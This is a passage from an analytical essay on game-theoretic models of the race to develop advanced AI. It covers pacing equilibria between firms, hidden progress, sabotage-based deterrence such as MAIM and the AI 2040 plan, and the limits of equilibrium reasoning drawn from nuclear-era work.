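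A higher hazard has a similar effect on the equilibria, so a less dangerous technology can produce more racing. But fast safety progress does not always eliminate the racing equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and grows slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety moves almost as fast as the firms can.

Patience matters less than the folk theorem might suggest. If the hazard rises with distance, patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later part of the race, which favours pacing. But if the hazard is constant, the cutoffs don't depend on the discount rate r.

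### Threats that depend on history

Under Markov strategies, firms cannot punish a past breach once they are level again. Grim trigger allows such punishment, but Fudenberg and Koh show that with these profits it does not sustain pacing at lower hazards, although it sustained Baseline in the RAND game. For hazards that never exceed (1 − g)α, permanent joint pacing is a subgame-perfect outcome exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing together, which again gives the lower cutoff. A firm can always secure the racing payoff by racing, so no threat can push it below that. In the RAND game the threat could help because a lone accelerator earned more than it would in a mutual race, and the rival's response removed that advantage. Here the rival responds instantly to a breach, so the firm that breaches never gains that advantage.

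Fudenberg and Koh show that a more elaborate agreement can earn both firms more than pacing would. In the middle region, if the hazard is constant and r + λ is less than α, the firms can take turns, with one racing ahead while the other waits, under the threat of permanent racing if either breaks the pattern. But they earn the extra profit above the safety threshold, so their cooperation exposes everyone to danger that pacing would have avoided.

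It is natural to ask what all the subgame-perfect equilibria have in common. In the low region, Fudenberg and Koh prove that perpetual racing is the only outcome from a tie on the threshold if the firms also discount enough, specifically if

r + λ > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

In the worked case, r is 3 and the hazard λ is 0.3, so r + λ is 3.3. The right-hand side is 5, so the proof doesn't cover this case, though it would if r were 5. Permanent pacing still fails at r = 3, but the theorem doesn't settle whether firms could sustain a more complicated form of partial restraint.

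They also derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date, which applies when r > α, g > ½ and the firms start level on the threshold. The worked case has g = ½, so the limit doesn't apply to it. A disaster ruins both firms, so if one firm pauses, its rival still has a selfish reason to avoid disaster. This guarantees the pausing firm a minimum payoff, and applying the same reasoning at earlier and earlier points raises that minimum. Too much danger would leave at least one firm with less than this minimum, which can't happen in equilibrium. The total exposure to the hazard by date t therefore can't exceed some amount Λ(t), and the probability of disaster by then is at most 1 − e^(−Λ(t)).

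The usefulness of this limit depends on the parameters. Suppose g = 0.99 and the hazard is a constant 10, with α = 2 and β = 1 as before. These values are deep in the region where racing everywhere is not an equilibrium. With r = 3, the formula limits the probability of disaster by date 0.5 to 99.1%, compared with 99.3% if both firms race throughout. With r = 20, the limit for date 0.1 is 49%, compared with 63%. When the limit is loose, the proof can't exclude such dangerous equilibria, though they may not exist. Reading "only pacing" as a guarantee of safety is risky because Theorem 1 excludes one particular racing strategy, and firms that condition on history may have others.

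### Hidden progress

So far each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately, but AI companies often use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag L. A firm's new capability earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to its rival only L units of time after the firm develops it. (The assumption about risk is strong, since a model could cause harm inside the company that built it.) A firm that breaks away can race unseen for that long, and has a lead of (1 − g)L by the time its rival responds.

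Pacing fails at every lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag L is no greater than a critical value. This result requires the effective hazard to be at least (1 − g)(α − β) and the hazard itself to stay below (1 − g)α at every distance. In the worked case, the critical lag is 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. Less dangerous races in this region need faster detection because the gap between the values of pacing and racing is smaller, so a small hidden lead is enough to close it.

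These are Nash equilibria, which need not be subgame perfect. Joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium, whatever the lag and the hazard, because a firm that is level with a racing rival can't make the frontier safer by slowing down. When the hazard is high, pacing can remain an equilibrium despite secrecy, but two firms that already expect each other to race still have no reason to slow down.

The model's time unit has no fixed length, so a critical lag of 0.61 could mean months or years. For an example in years, suppose a firm's own racing would multiply its profits by 2.7 a year if its rival stood still (α = 1), and the rival's racing would cut them by almost the same factor (β = 0.9). With a discount rate of 30%, g = 0.5 and a hazard of 10% a year, pacing survives a lag of up to about five months. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that ordinary secrecy about unreleased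 models could create a long enough lag to end pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in AI companies could shorten the lag by reporting on internal models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a related condition for states. Between equally capable countries, an agreement holds only if a secret breakout would need a lead at least as long as a critical window to become decisive. If a shorter lead would settle the race, the other country has too little time to respond. Near-equality makes a leader more willing to wait in the pacing equilibrium, but it also means that a country that cheats doesn't first have to catch up.

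*Racing to Ruin* treats the delay in detecting a stop as random instead of fixed. When detection is slow enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With faster detection, the race ends in every equilibrium, but each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. While they wait for each other, the technology passes the ceiling. Under a further condition on payoffs, the expected overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay.

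Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops, in a setting where two firms that trusted each other would stop immediately. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing until disaster are both equilibria. At high levels, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In the intermediate range, a modest improvement in monitoring can destroy the equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, because it makes waiting for proof more attractive than stopping first. A larger improvement restores that equilibrium. An agreement that improves inspections step by step might therefore become less stable for a time.

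### More than two firms

The pacing model has two firms, but there are at least a handful of leading AI developers. With perfect visibility, the argument for the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms, since each firm that stops knows the rest will see it and stop too. Relying on trust gets harder as the number of firms grows. If a firm is 90% sure that each of five rivals will stop, and its doubts about them are independent, it is only 59% sure that all five will, and the hazard continues if even one races on.

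Some rivals may also be outside the agreement. If two American firms pace and a Chinese firm doesn't, their pacing can keep people safe only until the Chinese firm catches up and sets the frontier itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets its deadline by when such a rival would catch up. It cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. Catching up would take longer than the current lead, presumably because the rival would have to do more of the work itself without an advancing leader to follow.

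### An uncertain hazard

Firms in the model know the hazard and can see the safety threshold. Neither is true of AI, and uncertainty does more than blur the cutoffs. Suppose a firm in the worked case thinks there is an 80% chance that racing carries no danger at all and a 20% chance that the hazard is 4.5. Its average estimate is 0.9, the same as in the middle row of the table. But racing is now worth

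0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/6.5 = 0.431,

which is more than the 0.40 from pacing. A firm that is sure of a hazard of 0.9 would pace with a willing rival, while this one races whatever its rival does. The reason is that a firm can lose its future profits only once. Raising an already high hazard does little further harm to it, so the chance that there is no danger outweighs the chance that the danger is extreme. Real uncertainty about AI risk looks more like this split than like agreement on a middling number.

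Disagreement does the same damage here as in the RAND game. If two level firms put the hazard at 0.3 and 0.9, both race.

In the model, safety also advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. But a slower frontier could slow safety progress if safety researchers need access to ever more capable models or depend on money that only rapid growth provides. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing would be worth no more than racing if g fell from 0.5 to 0.1. Pacing could also speed up safety progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a pause in which companies move computing power from capability research to safety research, which should raise g. The size of that increase is uncertain, and the case for pacing depends heavily on it.

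### A prize for finishing first

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, profits change smoothly with capability, and no firm ever wins. This assumption fits the AGI race least well, at least as Aschenbrenner describes it. If the first firm to reach some capability threshold gained a lasting advantage, a leader would be much less willing to let its rival catch up. The pacing model includes almost none of the contest for first place, to which Gan attributes most of the extra risk in his own model.

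A small prize for racing would be enough to end joint pacing. At a hazard of 0.9, joint pacing is worth 0.055 more than joint racing, or about a seventh of the value of pacing. If racing also gave each firm a chance at a prize that pacing did not, and that chance was worth more than 0.055, either firm would start racing, even if its rival responded at once. At a hazard of 1.2, the chance would have to be worth more than 0.088. If it were worth as much as pacing itself, no hazard would be high enough to keep the firms pacing, since a firm can't lose more than its future profits.

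Firms might instead share the prize or trade it for something else. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a race over time in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology in return for the leader's other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing. When the rewards of being ahead are high, however, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals lies within a certain range. The leader must have enough to offer and be able to share it without losing its lead.

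## The view that threats of sabotage can stabilise restraint

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model can punish a rival only by racing. States can punish a rival more harshly by wrecking its project. Fudenberg and Koh mention two proposals, one from 2025 and one from 2026, in which the United States and China would sustain cooperation by threatening each other's data centres. If such threats work, restraint could survive even when first place is worth a great deal.

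### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state refrains from an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI because it expects its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, by anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on a data centre.

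This is both a claim about the present and a plan. The claim is that MAIM "already describes" the position of the leading AI powers, although the same document says more cautiously elsewhere that such a regime "may soon exist". The plan is to make the regime more stable, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, summarises the measures. The plan asks states to set out a ladder of increasingly severe sabotage, discuss which developments would provoke it, verify what their rivals are doing, and avoid protecting their own data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

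The evidence for the claim is mostly about how vulnerable AI projects are to disruption. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, that security at most labs is lax, and that powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. They add that preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is routine work for spies and military hackers.

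This suggests that states could sabotage each other, but not that the threat is holding any state back. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They also report that most frontier AI companies are planning for an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, which is what they want the threat to deter. They call the default regime "unstructured preemption", which their measures would turn into something more stable. On that description, states would still have to build most of the deterrence.

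### A bid and a response

A two-step game shows what must be true for the threat to work. Country 1 either refrains or bids for dominance. If it bids, Country 2 either sabotages the project or tolerates it. The payoffs below are illustrative and don't come from *Superintelligence Strategy*. They include a 15-point deduction for Country 2 if it attempts sabotage, whether or not the sabotage succeeds.

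| What happens | Country 1's payoff | Country 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 refrains | 60 | 60 |
| Country 1 bids, Country 2 tolerates it | 90 | 10 |
| Country 1 bids, sabotage succeeds | 40 | 45 |
| Country 1 bids, sabotage fails | 90 | −5 |

Suppose first that sabotage always succeeds. At the second step, Country 2 gets 45 by sabotaging a bid and 10 by tolerating it, so it would carry out the threat. Country 1 therefore expects 40 from bidding and 60 from refraining, so it refrains. This equilibrium is subgame-perfect, and the threat sustains it without any sabotage taking place.

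Now let s be the probability that sabotage succeeds. Country 2 will attempt it only if

45s − 5(1 − s) > 10, or s > 0.3.

In words, the chance of success times the harm that sabotage would prevent (50) must exceed its cost (15). Country 2 also has to see the bid in time, which happens with probability d. If Country 1 knows that Country 2 will sabotage any bid it sees, it refrains only if

90 − 50ds < 60, or ds > 0.6.

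The second condition is stricter, so a threat can be credible and still not deter. If d is 0.9 and s is 0.5, Country 2 would sabotage any bid it saw, but Country 1 expects 67.5 from bidding, so it bids anyway and sabotage usually follows.

Country 1 must also believe the threat. If d is 0.9 and s is 0.8, Country 1 expects 54 from bidding when it is sure that Country 2 will attack in response. If it sees only a 70% chance of an attack, it expects about 65, so it bids. Country 2 then attacks, and the two end up in a conflict that better communication could have prevented.

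These results depend on a failed bid leaving Country 1 worse off than restraint. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, deny that it would. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's account of the commentary, a state that halts its AI programme ends up about as badly off as one whose programme is destroyed by a rival, since both lose the programme. In the example, Country 1's payoff from a failed bid would then be 60 instead of 40, and it would bid unless it was certain that Country 2 would stop it.

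Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage threats would still help, because a determined state would have to spend resources protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions. They also propose directing the threat at especially risky methods, such as recursion, instead of at AI development in general. The second reply seems better. A state that gave up only autonomous AI research would keep its data centres and the income from ordinary AI, so it would have much more to lose from an attack than from restraint. This works only if its rivals can tell autonomous AI research apart from its other AI work.

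### When sabotage is the bad outcome

Sabotage has almost the opposite role in Root's RAND paper. Mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium of its one-shot game, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Each country attacks without waiting for the other to make a bid for AI dominance.

One change to the example is enough to turn an unused threat into this outcome. So far, Country 2 has gained nothing by attacking a country that refrains. It would pay 15 and get 45 instead of 60. Suppose instead that each country gains 20 whenever it sets back its rival, perhaps because it cares about their relative power, and loses 20 when its rival sets it back. If sabotage always works, the payoffs are as follows. (Root's own payoffs differ.)

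| | Country 2: no sabotage | Country 2: sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: no sabotage | 60, 60 | 40, 65 |
| Country 1: sabotage | 65, 40 | 45, 45 |

Sabotage is now the dominant strategy for both countries, even though both would be better off if neither used it. This only requires that a country gain more from hurting a restrained rival than it loses by attacking. A deterrent threat includes a promise not to attack a rival that holds back, and here neither country would keep that promise. Without the promise, the threat can even encourage a bid. If Country 2 will attack regardless and succeeds 80% of the time, Country 1's expected payoff is 44 if it refrains and 54 if it makes a bid that Country 2 detects 90% of the time.

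It isn't clear which model is more realistic. Attacking a nuclear-armed country's data centres to slow its ordinary economic growth would be extremely reckless, which favours Hendrycks and colleagues' model. But covert interference is much less risky, and states do try to hold back rivals that haven't yet made a bid for dominance. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 for that purpose, although export controls are far milder than sabotage.

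Root then adds further features to the game and finds that "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough make the competition worse. In the two-step example, a larger prize makes the threat of sabotage more believable but less likely to be enough to deter Country 1. If a tolerated bid gave Country 1 140 and Country 2 −40, Country 2 would attempt sabotage at a success rate as low as 15%, but deterring Country 1 would require ds to be above 0.8 instead of 0.6.

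Repetition also makes matters worse in Root's analysis, although grim trigger can sustain restraint in the repeated RAND game. The folk theorem allows both results. Sabotage may leave its victim too weak to retaliate in later rounds, and there would be no later rounds after a decisive breakthrough.

The possibility of pre-emptive strikes means that a country may attack out of fear as well as ambition. Under the first set of payoffs, attacking a restrained rival gains nothing. If a country that strikes first gets 45 and protects itself from being struck, while being struck would leave it with 40, striking first is the better choice only when it thinks an attack is more than 75% likely. If being struck also means losing the whole race, and so leaves it with 10, the threshold falls to 30%. Each country's preparations then give the other a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer peace.

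Only the last version offers some hope. It includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and Root finds that these could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. They presumably work like the shared cost c in the other RAND model. But if sabotage is possible, a country that fears a rival's AI might escape control also has a stronger reason to attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a recursion would alarm even allies because of that risk.

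### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which a nuclear power doesn't attack because the victim could still destroy it afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja describe that comparison as a teaching aid. They liken MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, since states would threaten to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate for an attack.

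This answers some objections from Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who doubt that states could retaliate reliably or identify who had attacked them. Sabotage can stop a project without either, because a saboteur doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, and a disabled data centre stays disabled whether or not its owner knows who was responsible. But the escalation ladder is also supposed to warn rivals, and a state that blames a failed training run on a software bug won't learn that it has crossed a line.

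MAIM also depends much more on timing than nuclear deterrence does. A country with submarines at sea can retaliate after a surprise attack, whereas a country that notices a successful bid for AI dominance too late may have nothing left to threaten. The comparison with Iran is also imperfect, because Iran kept enriching uranium through years of sabotage. That history suggests sabotage can delay a determined state, but it is weaker evidence that the threat of sabotage makes a state give up.

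*Nuclear fallacy*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the advantage of being first removes the logic of MAD altogether, because it gives each side an incentive to launch an unfinished, unsafe AGI before the other can, even if both know the danger. That argument assumes that neither side can stop the other's launch. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that each side can, so the disagreement is largely about how long a bid to be first would take and how visible it would be.

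Hendrycks and Khoja also set a lower standard of success for MAIM than for MAD. MAIM would only have to hold for some years, until states could move to a system they could verify.

### Red lines and hidden projects

Critics have complained that MAIM has no clear red lines, meaning thresholds that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is one, and that deterrence doesn't always need precise thresholds. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but rivals seem unwilling to test it.

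But a government knows when it is attacking a power grid, even if it can't predict the response. AI research can become autonomous gradually, so a company might cross the line without any single decision to do so, and its government might honestly deny that it had. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a vague threshold such as "AGI" would be useless, and propose ongoing talks to make the lines clearer.

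David Abecassis raises a harder problem: a recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that verification would allow states to set earlier red lines if necessary. In the example, if sabotage succeeds 80% of the time, Country 2 needs at least a 75% chance of detecting the bid in time. Spies with a 20% chance of discovering it each month would need seven months to reach that threshold.

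Country 1 can lower d by hiding the project and lower s by spreading it out. Suppose that it runs the project at three sites, any one of which could finish it alone, and that an attack on each has an independent 80% chance of success. The chance of disabling all three is about 51%, so Country 1 would bid even if Country 2 were certain to notice. Present data centres are easier targets than this, but a country that took the threat seriously would have a reason to make them harder to attack.

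Jason Ross Arnold warns that poor visibility and sudden jumps in capability could catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this but say it is a problem with any race to superintelligence, not with MAIM in particular. Their reply is only half convincing, because secrecy would make any race more dangerous, but it also weakens MAIM by removing one of the conditions for deterrence.

### Escalation and false alarms

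Rehman and colleagues worry that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. In the example, if Country 2 can't tell whether a project is a bid, and sabotage works 80% of the time, it does better to attack whenever it thinks a bid is more than 37.5% likely. It would therefore attack some projects that were probably harmless. If Country 1 expects such mistakes to disable its programme more than 30% of the time when it holds back, it does better to bid.

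Rehman and colleagues also call the threat unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja see it as self-defence against a rival seeking total power, and expect norms to shift as governments come to understand what is at stake. They argue that tensions would rise without MAIM too, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects. An escalation ladder would at least let states start with milder steps and talk between steps.

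The steps that carry the smallest losses for Country 2 may also be the least effective. With a minor cyberattack, it might lose only 15 points but cause only a short delay. A missile strike might be certain to work, and Country 2 would then accept a loss of up to 50 points to carry it out. But if the strike had a one-in-ten chance of starting a war in which Country 2 lost another 400 points, its expected loss would rise from 15 to 55, and it would tolerate the bid instead. This is one way to make sense of Mazarr's claim, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that the MAIM threat "just isn't credible". Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in its place. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also considers a future that relies on threats of sabotage and judges its risk of catastrophic harm unacceptable.

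But resilience can weaken deterrence. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, recommends preparing to withstand a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities, without trying to win or slow the race. Suppose such preparations gave Country 2 a payoff of 50 instead of 10 when it tolerated a bid. Sabotage would no longer be worthwhile for Country 2, and Country 1 would know that. The bid would be less disastrous for Country 2 but more likely, unless resilience reduced the prize enough to make the bid pointless.

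### Agreeing to destruction in advance

The 2026 proposal that Fudenberg and Koh mention, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, makes sabotage part of a treaty. In its Plan A scenario, which the group describes as a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal would ban rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, open the research at frontier training centres to public view, and let companies in several countries reach similar capabilities. If the deal broke down, the countries would lose the computing power they had added since signing it, for example through kill switches that their rivals controlled.

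In the two-step game, openness raises the chance of seeing a bid, while kill switches make sabotage more reliable and much easier, since neither side would need to fire a missile. But they also make it easier to attack a rival that has kept its word, which is what goes wrong in Root's game. Plan A partly guards against this because a country that used its switches without cause would presumably lose its own new computing power as well.

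The deal depends on finding the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that both governments would restrict sales to licensed customers, send in auditors, and trace existing chips through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them. A secret project with all the remaining chips would have about one sixty-sixth of the computing power that the governments had found. But if better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, after six years the hidden chips could do roughly what the others could do at the start. The supervised projects would also improve, so the danger depends on how quickly they were allowed to advance.

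In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that many of the necessary verification systems don't exist, by the project's own assessment, yet the scenario has them working worldwide in about three years. He adds that each side would have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and self-interest.

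Governments would also have to see the danger of falling behind. In the discussion *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?*, a commenter defending Plan A concedes that the argument for China wanting a deal becomes much weaker if China catches up, or doesn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The commenter adds that the United States would be more likely to want a deal if China had caught up.

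## The view that equilibrium is a poor forecast

People who write about racing, restraint and sabotage disagree over which outcomes are equilibria, but most of them treat an equilibrium as a guide to what governments and companies will do. Game theorists have offered two justifications for this, but neither fits the race to AGI well. Players might reason their way to an equilibrium, or they might learn it by playing the same game many times.

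### What the players would have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what players must know to reach an equilibrium by reasoning. They first observe that if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each player is choosing its best action against the others' actual choices. Here, a rational player maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, and to know something is to assign it a probability of 1.

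A government rarely knows what its rival will do, so their main results instead use conjectures, which are each player's probability estimates of what the others will do. With two players, if each knows both sides' payoffs, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

The countries' actions may not form an equilibrium, however. In the RAND game with a shared cost of c = 20, suppose each country thinks the other is 80% likely to choose Baseline, and each knows that the other thinks so. Each country then expects the same payoff from either action, so Country 1 could choose Baseline while Country 2 accelerates. That pair of actions isn't an equilibrium, although the countries meet every condition.

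The assumption that each country knows its rival's conjecture is also demanding. Suppose that Country 1 puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 0.9, Country 2 puts it at 0.7, and neither knows the other's estimate. Each reasons soundly from its own estimate, so Country 1 chooses Baseline and Country 2 accelerates, for payoffs of 24 and 56. If Country 2 had known Country 1's estimate, it would have predicted that Country 1 would choose Baseline, chosen Baseline itself and got 60.

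With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger's result requires two stronger conditions. The players must have a common prior, meaning their probability estimates differ only because they have different information. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

One of their examples shows what can go wrong otherwise. Two players each choose heads or tails. One wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ, so in equilibrium each chooses heads half the time. A third player can either take a certain 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. If the first two choose independently, they match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and the third player should refuse it. But suppose the third player thinks they will match three quarters of the time, while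 still thinking that each is equally likely to choose heads or tails. The bet is then worth 2.25, so the third player takes it, which would never happen in equilibrium. This can happen even if all three players are rational, know that they all are, and agree about how likely each of the first two is to choose heads.

A third AI company could similarly agree with everyone else about how likely each of two rivals is to pause, but disagree about how likely the two are to pause together. A common prior also seems implausible in AI, since well-informed people who have read much of the same evidence still give very different estimates of the danger.

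These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Aumann and Brandenburger note that players can reach an equilibrium by accident. Players also need to know much less when they have a dominant strategy. With c = 10, a country will accelerate as long as it is rational and knows its own payoffs. The objection is therefore strongest when the race is a stag hunt.

### Learning from experience

Nash described the other route, which he called mass action, in his 1950 doctoral thesis. Participants don't need to understand the whole game or reason in complicated ways. Each role has a large population, and members drawn at random play repeatedly and gather evidence about which actions work best. If average behaviour settles down, it must settle at an equilibrium, because otherwise some participants would learn to do something else. Nash left this discussion out of his 1951 article.

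Large populations can also help players know each other's conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car, who knows what statistics the salesman has about customers' bargaining and can therefore tell what he expects of her. They don't want to make too much of the story, and it would be hard to tell a similar one about AGI, because nobody has statistics on how governments behave when they are about to develop it.

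AI companies get plenty of practice at releasing models, but they may learn the wrong lesson from it. If a shortcut in testing has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each time, a company has a 67% chance of taking it twenty times without a disaster. The company would then have good evidence that the shortcut is useful but almost no evidence about how dangerous it is.

### Choosing between equilibria

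Even when players know everything that Aumann and Brandenburger require, their game may have several equilibria. In another of their examples, two players each get 2 if both choose C, 1 if both choose D, and nothing otherwise. If each knows that the other will choose D, both choose D, which is an equilibrium. Both choosing C is also an equilibrium and pays each player more, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it rather than D.

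Harsanyi, an expert on equilibrium selection, changed his mind about which rule to use. His 1988 theory with Selten introduced risk dominance but gave priority to an equilibrium that all the players preferred. In 1995, he proposed a new theory that relied on risk dominance instead. At c = 20, the first rule selects mutual restraint and the second selects mutual racing, so a forecaster who followed Harsanyi would have reversed the prediction without learning anything new about either country.

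Thomas Schelling suggested that people often coordinate on whichever equilibrium stands out, perhaps because of precedent or a public proposal. This seems realistic, but the payoff table doesn't include the history or public statements that make an outcome stand out, so a forecaster using his idea has to study those separately.

### Payoffs supplied by the analyst

The numbers in a payoff table are an analyst's estimate of what governments want, and the analyst also decides which outcomes to include. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did. Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built, but would only waste money if both did, so the memo favoured building. Jervis points out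 that the memo never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which strongly biased the analysis. Without that fourth outcome, an analyst can't tell whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

Modern models include all four outcomes, but modelers still have to choose the numbers. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk of catastrophe from racing on surveys of AI researchers. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. This is reasonable evidence of what researchers believe, but heads of government will decide whether to race. When two countries are equally matched and the runner-up gets nothing, a 15% risk leads a country to pause alongside its rival if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. If its leaders put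 the risk at 5% and expected racing to give the same advantage in speed, that figure would rise to about 6.8.

### The nuclear arms race as a perceptual dilemma

For the nuclear arms race, we can compare assumed payoffs with what politicians said they wanted. Analysts usually modelled it as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each superpower preferred to arm regardless of what the other did. The psychologist Scott Plous proposed that it was really a "perceptual dilemma". In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, Plous (1993) defines this as a situation in which each side ranks mutual arms reductions first and disarming while the other arms last, but believes that the other's first choice is to arm alone.

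The RAND game can represent this. Suppose both countries have the payoffs for c = 20, so each would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. But each wrongly believes its rival has the payoffs for c = 10, under which acceleration is dominant. Each therefore expects the other to accelerate and does the same, since accelerating against an accelerating rival yields 40 and holding back yields 24. Each then sees its rival accelerate, as it predicted, and has no reason to correct its mistake.

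The evidence comes mainly from surveys. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, combined survey data from the United States Senate with data from "surrogate Soviet political elites", who stood in for the Soviet leaders he couldn't survey. He also reviewed public declarations by both governments. He concluded that the two sides saw different payoff tables, neither of them correct. For the 1993 paper, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate the preferences of American and Soviet leaders, and again concluded that a perceptual dilemma was the better model.

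This evidence has weaknesses. A senator risks nothing by telling a researcher that mutual disarmament would be best, and a politician who wanted superiority would have good reason not to admit it. Stand-ins for Soviet leaders can only guess what those leaders wanted, and the Australian and Israeli legislators were judging two foreign governments. Judgements also varied. When researchers surveyed Australian federal parliamentarians, a chamber of commerce, army members and peace groups, the respondents more often saw a prisoner's dilemma than a perceptual dilemma.

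Plous also accepts that American and Soviet preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but he argues that the race had changed by the time he wrote. The psychologist Morton Deutsch judges that American leaders in the early years were "probably right" to believe that if the Soviet Union had developed the hydrogen bomb first, it would have tested it and tried to exploit its lead.

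These studies show that politicians' stated preferences could differ from the ones analysts had assigned to them, though they don't prove that the arms race was a misunderstanding. They also show that the arms build-up alone couldn't settle which preferences were right, since both models predict that the two sides will arm. But the models imply different remedies. A country that disarms first gives its rival an opening in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, whereas in a perceptual dilemma it may correct its rival's mistaken view of its preferences.

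In a follow-up experiment, Plous (1987) put people in either the perceptual dilemma or the prisoner's dilemma, facing a strategy that either kept to the status quo or made disarmament initiatives. The status quo strategy kept people competitive in both dilemmas. Initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

The 1993 paper recommends a clear series of initiatives with a time limit. An initiative is informative only if a rival unwilling to hold back would be less likely to make it than a willing one. Suppose a country thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is willing. It expects a willing rival to make a real cut 60% of the time and an unwilling one 10% of the time. If it sees a real cut, its confidence should rise to 86%, above the 80% it needs at c = 20. A speech that both kinds of rival are equally likely to make should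 leave its confidence at 50%. The time limit matters because the side that moves first risks the outcome it fears most.

### The security dilemma

Suspicion can also grow when neither side has misread the other's intentions. Jervis describes a security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also threaten other countries' trade and colonies. When Germany expanded its fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this argument half correct. Germany's fleet was aimed at Britain, but the British often overlooked how exposed German colonies and trade were to the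 British navy.

Jervis also argues that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may not match how vulnerable they are. American officials disagreed about how vulnerable the United States was when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviet Union built the bomb first. They were disagreeing about the American payoff for holding back alone, so an analyst who wanted to enter a single value for it would have had to take a side.

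### Players that are not single agents

Most models of the AI race treat a country or company as one player with one set of preferences. The habit is older than AI. In an essay on arms control, Jervis observes that explaining conflict by the lack of a world government draws attention to states rather than to interest groups or bureaucracies. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that there are several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives, but they model only the race between states.

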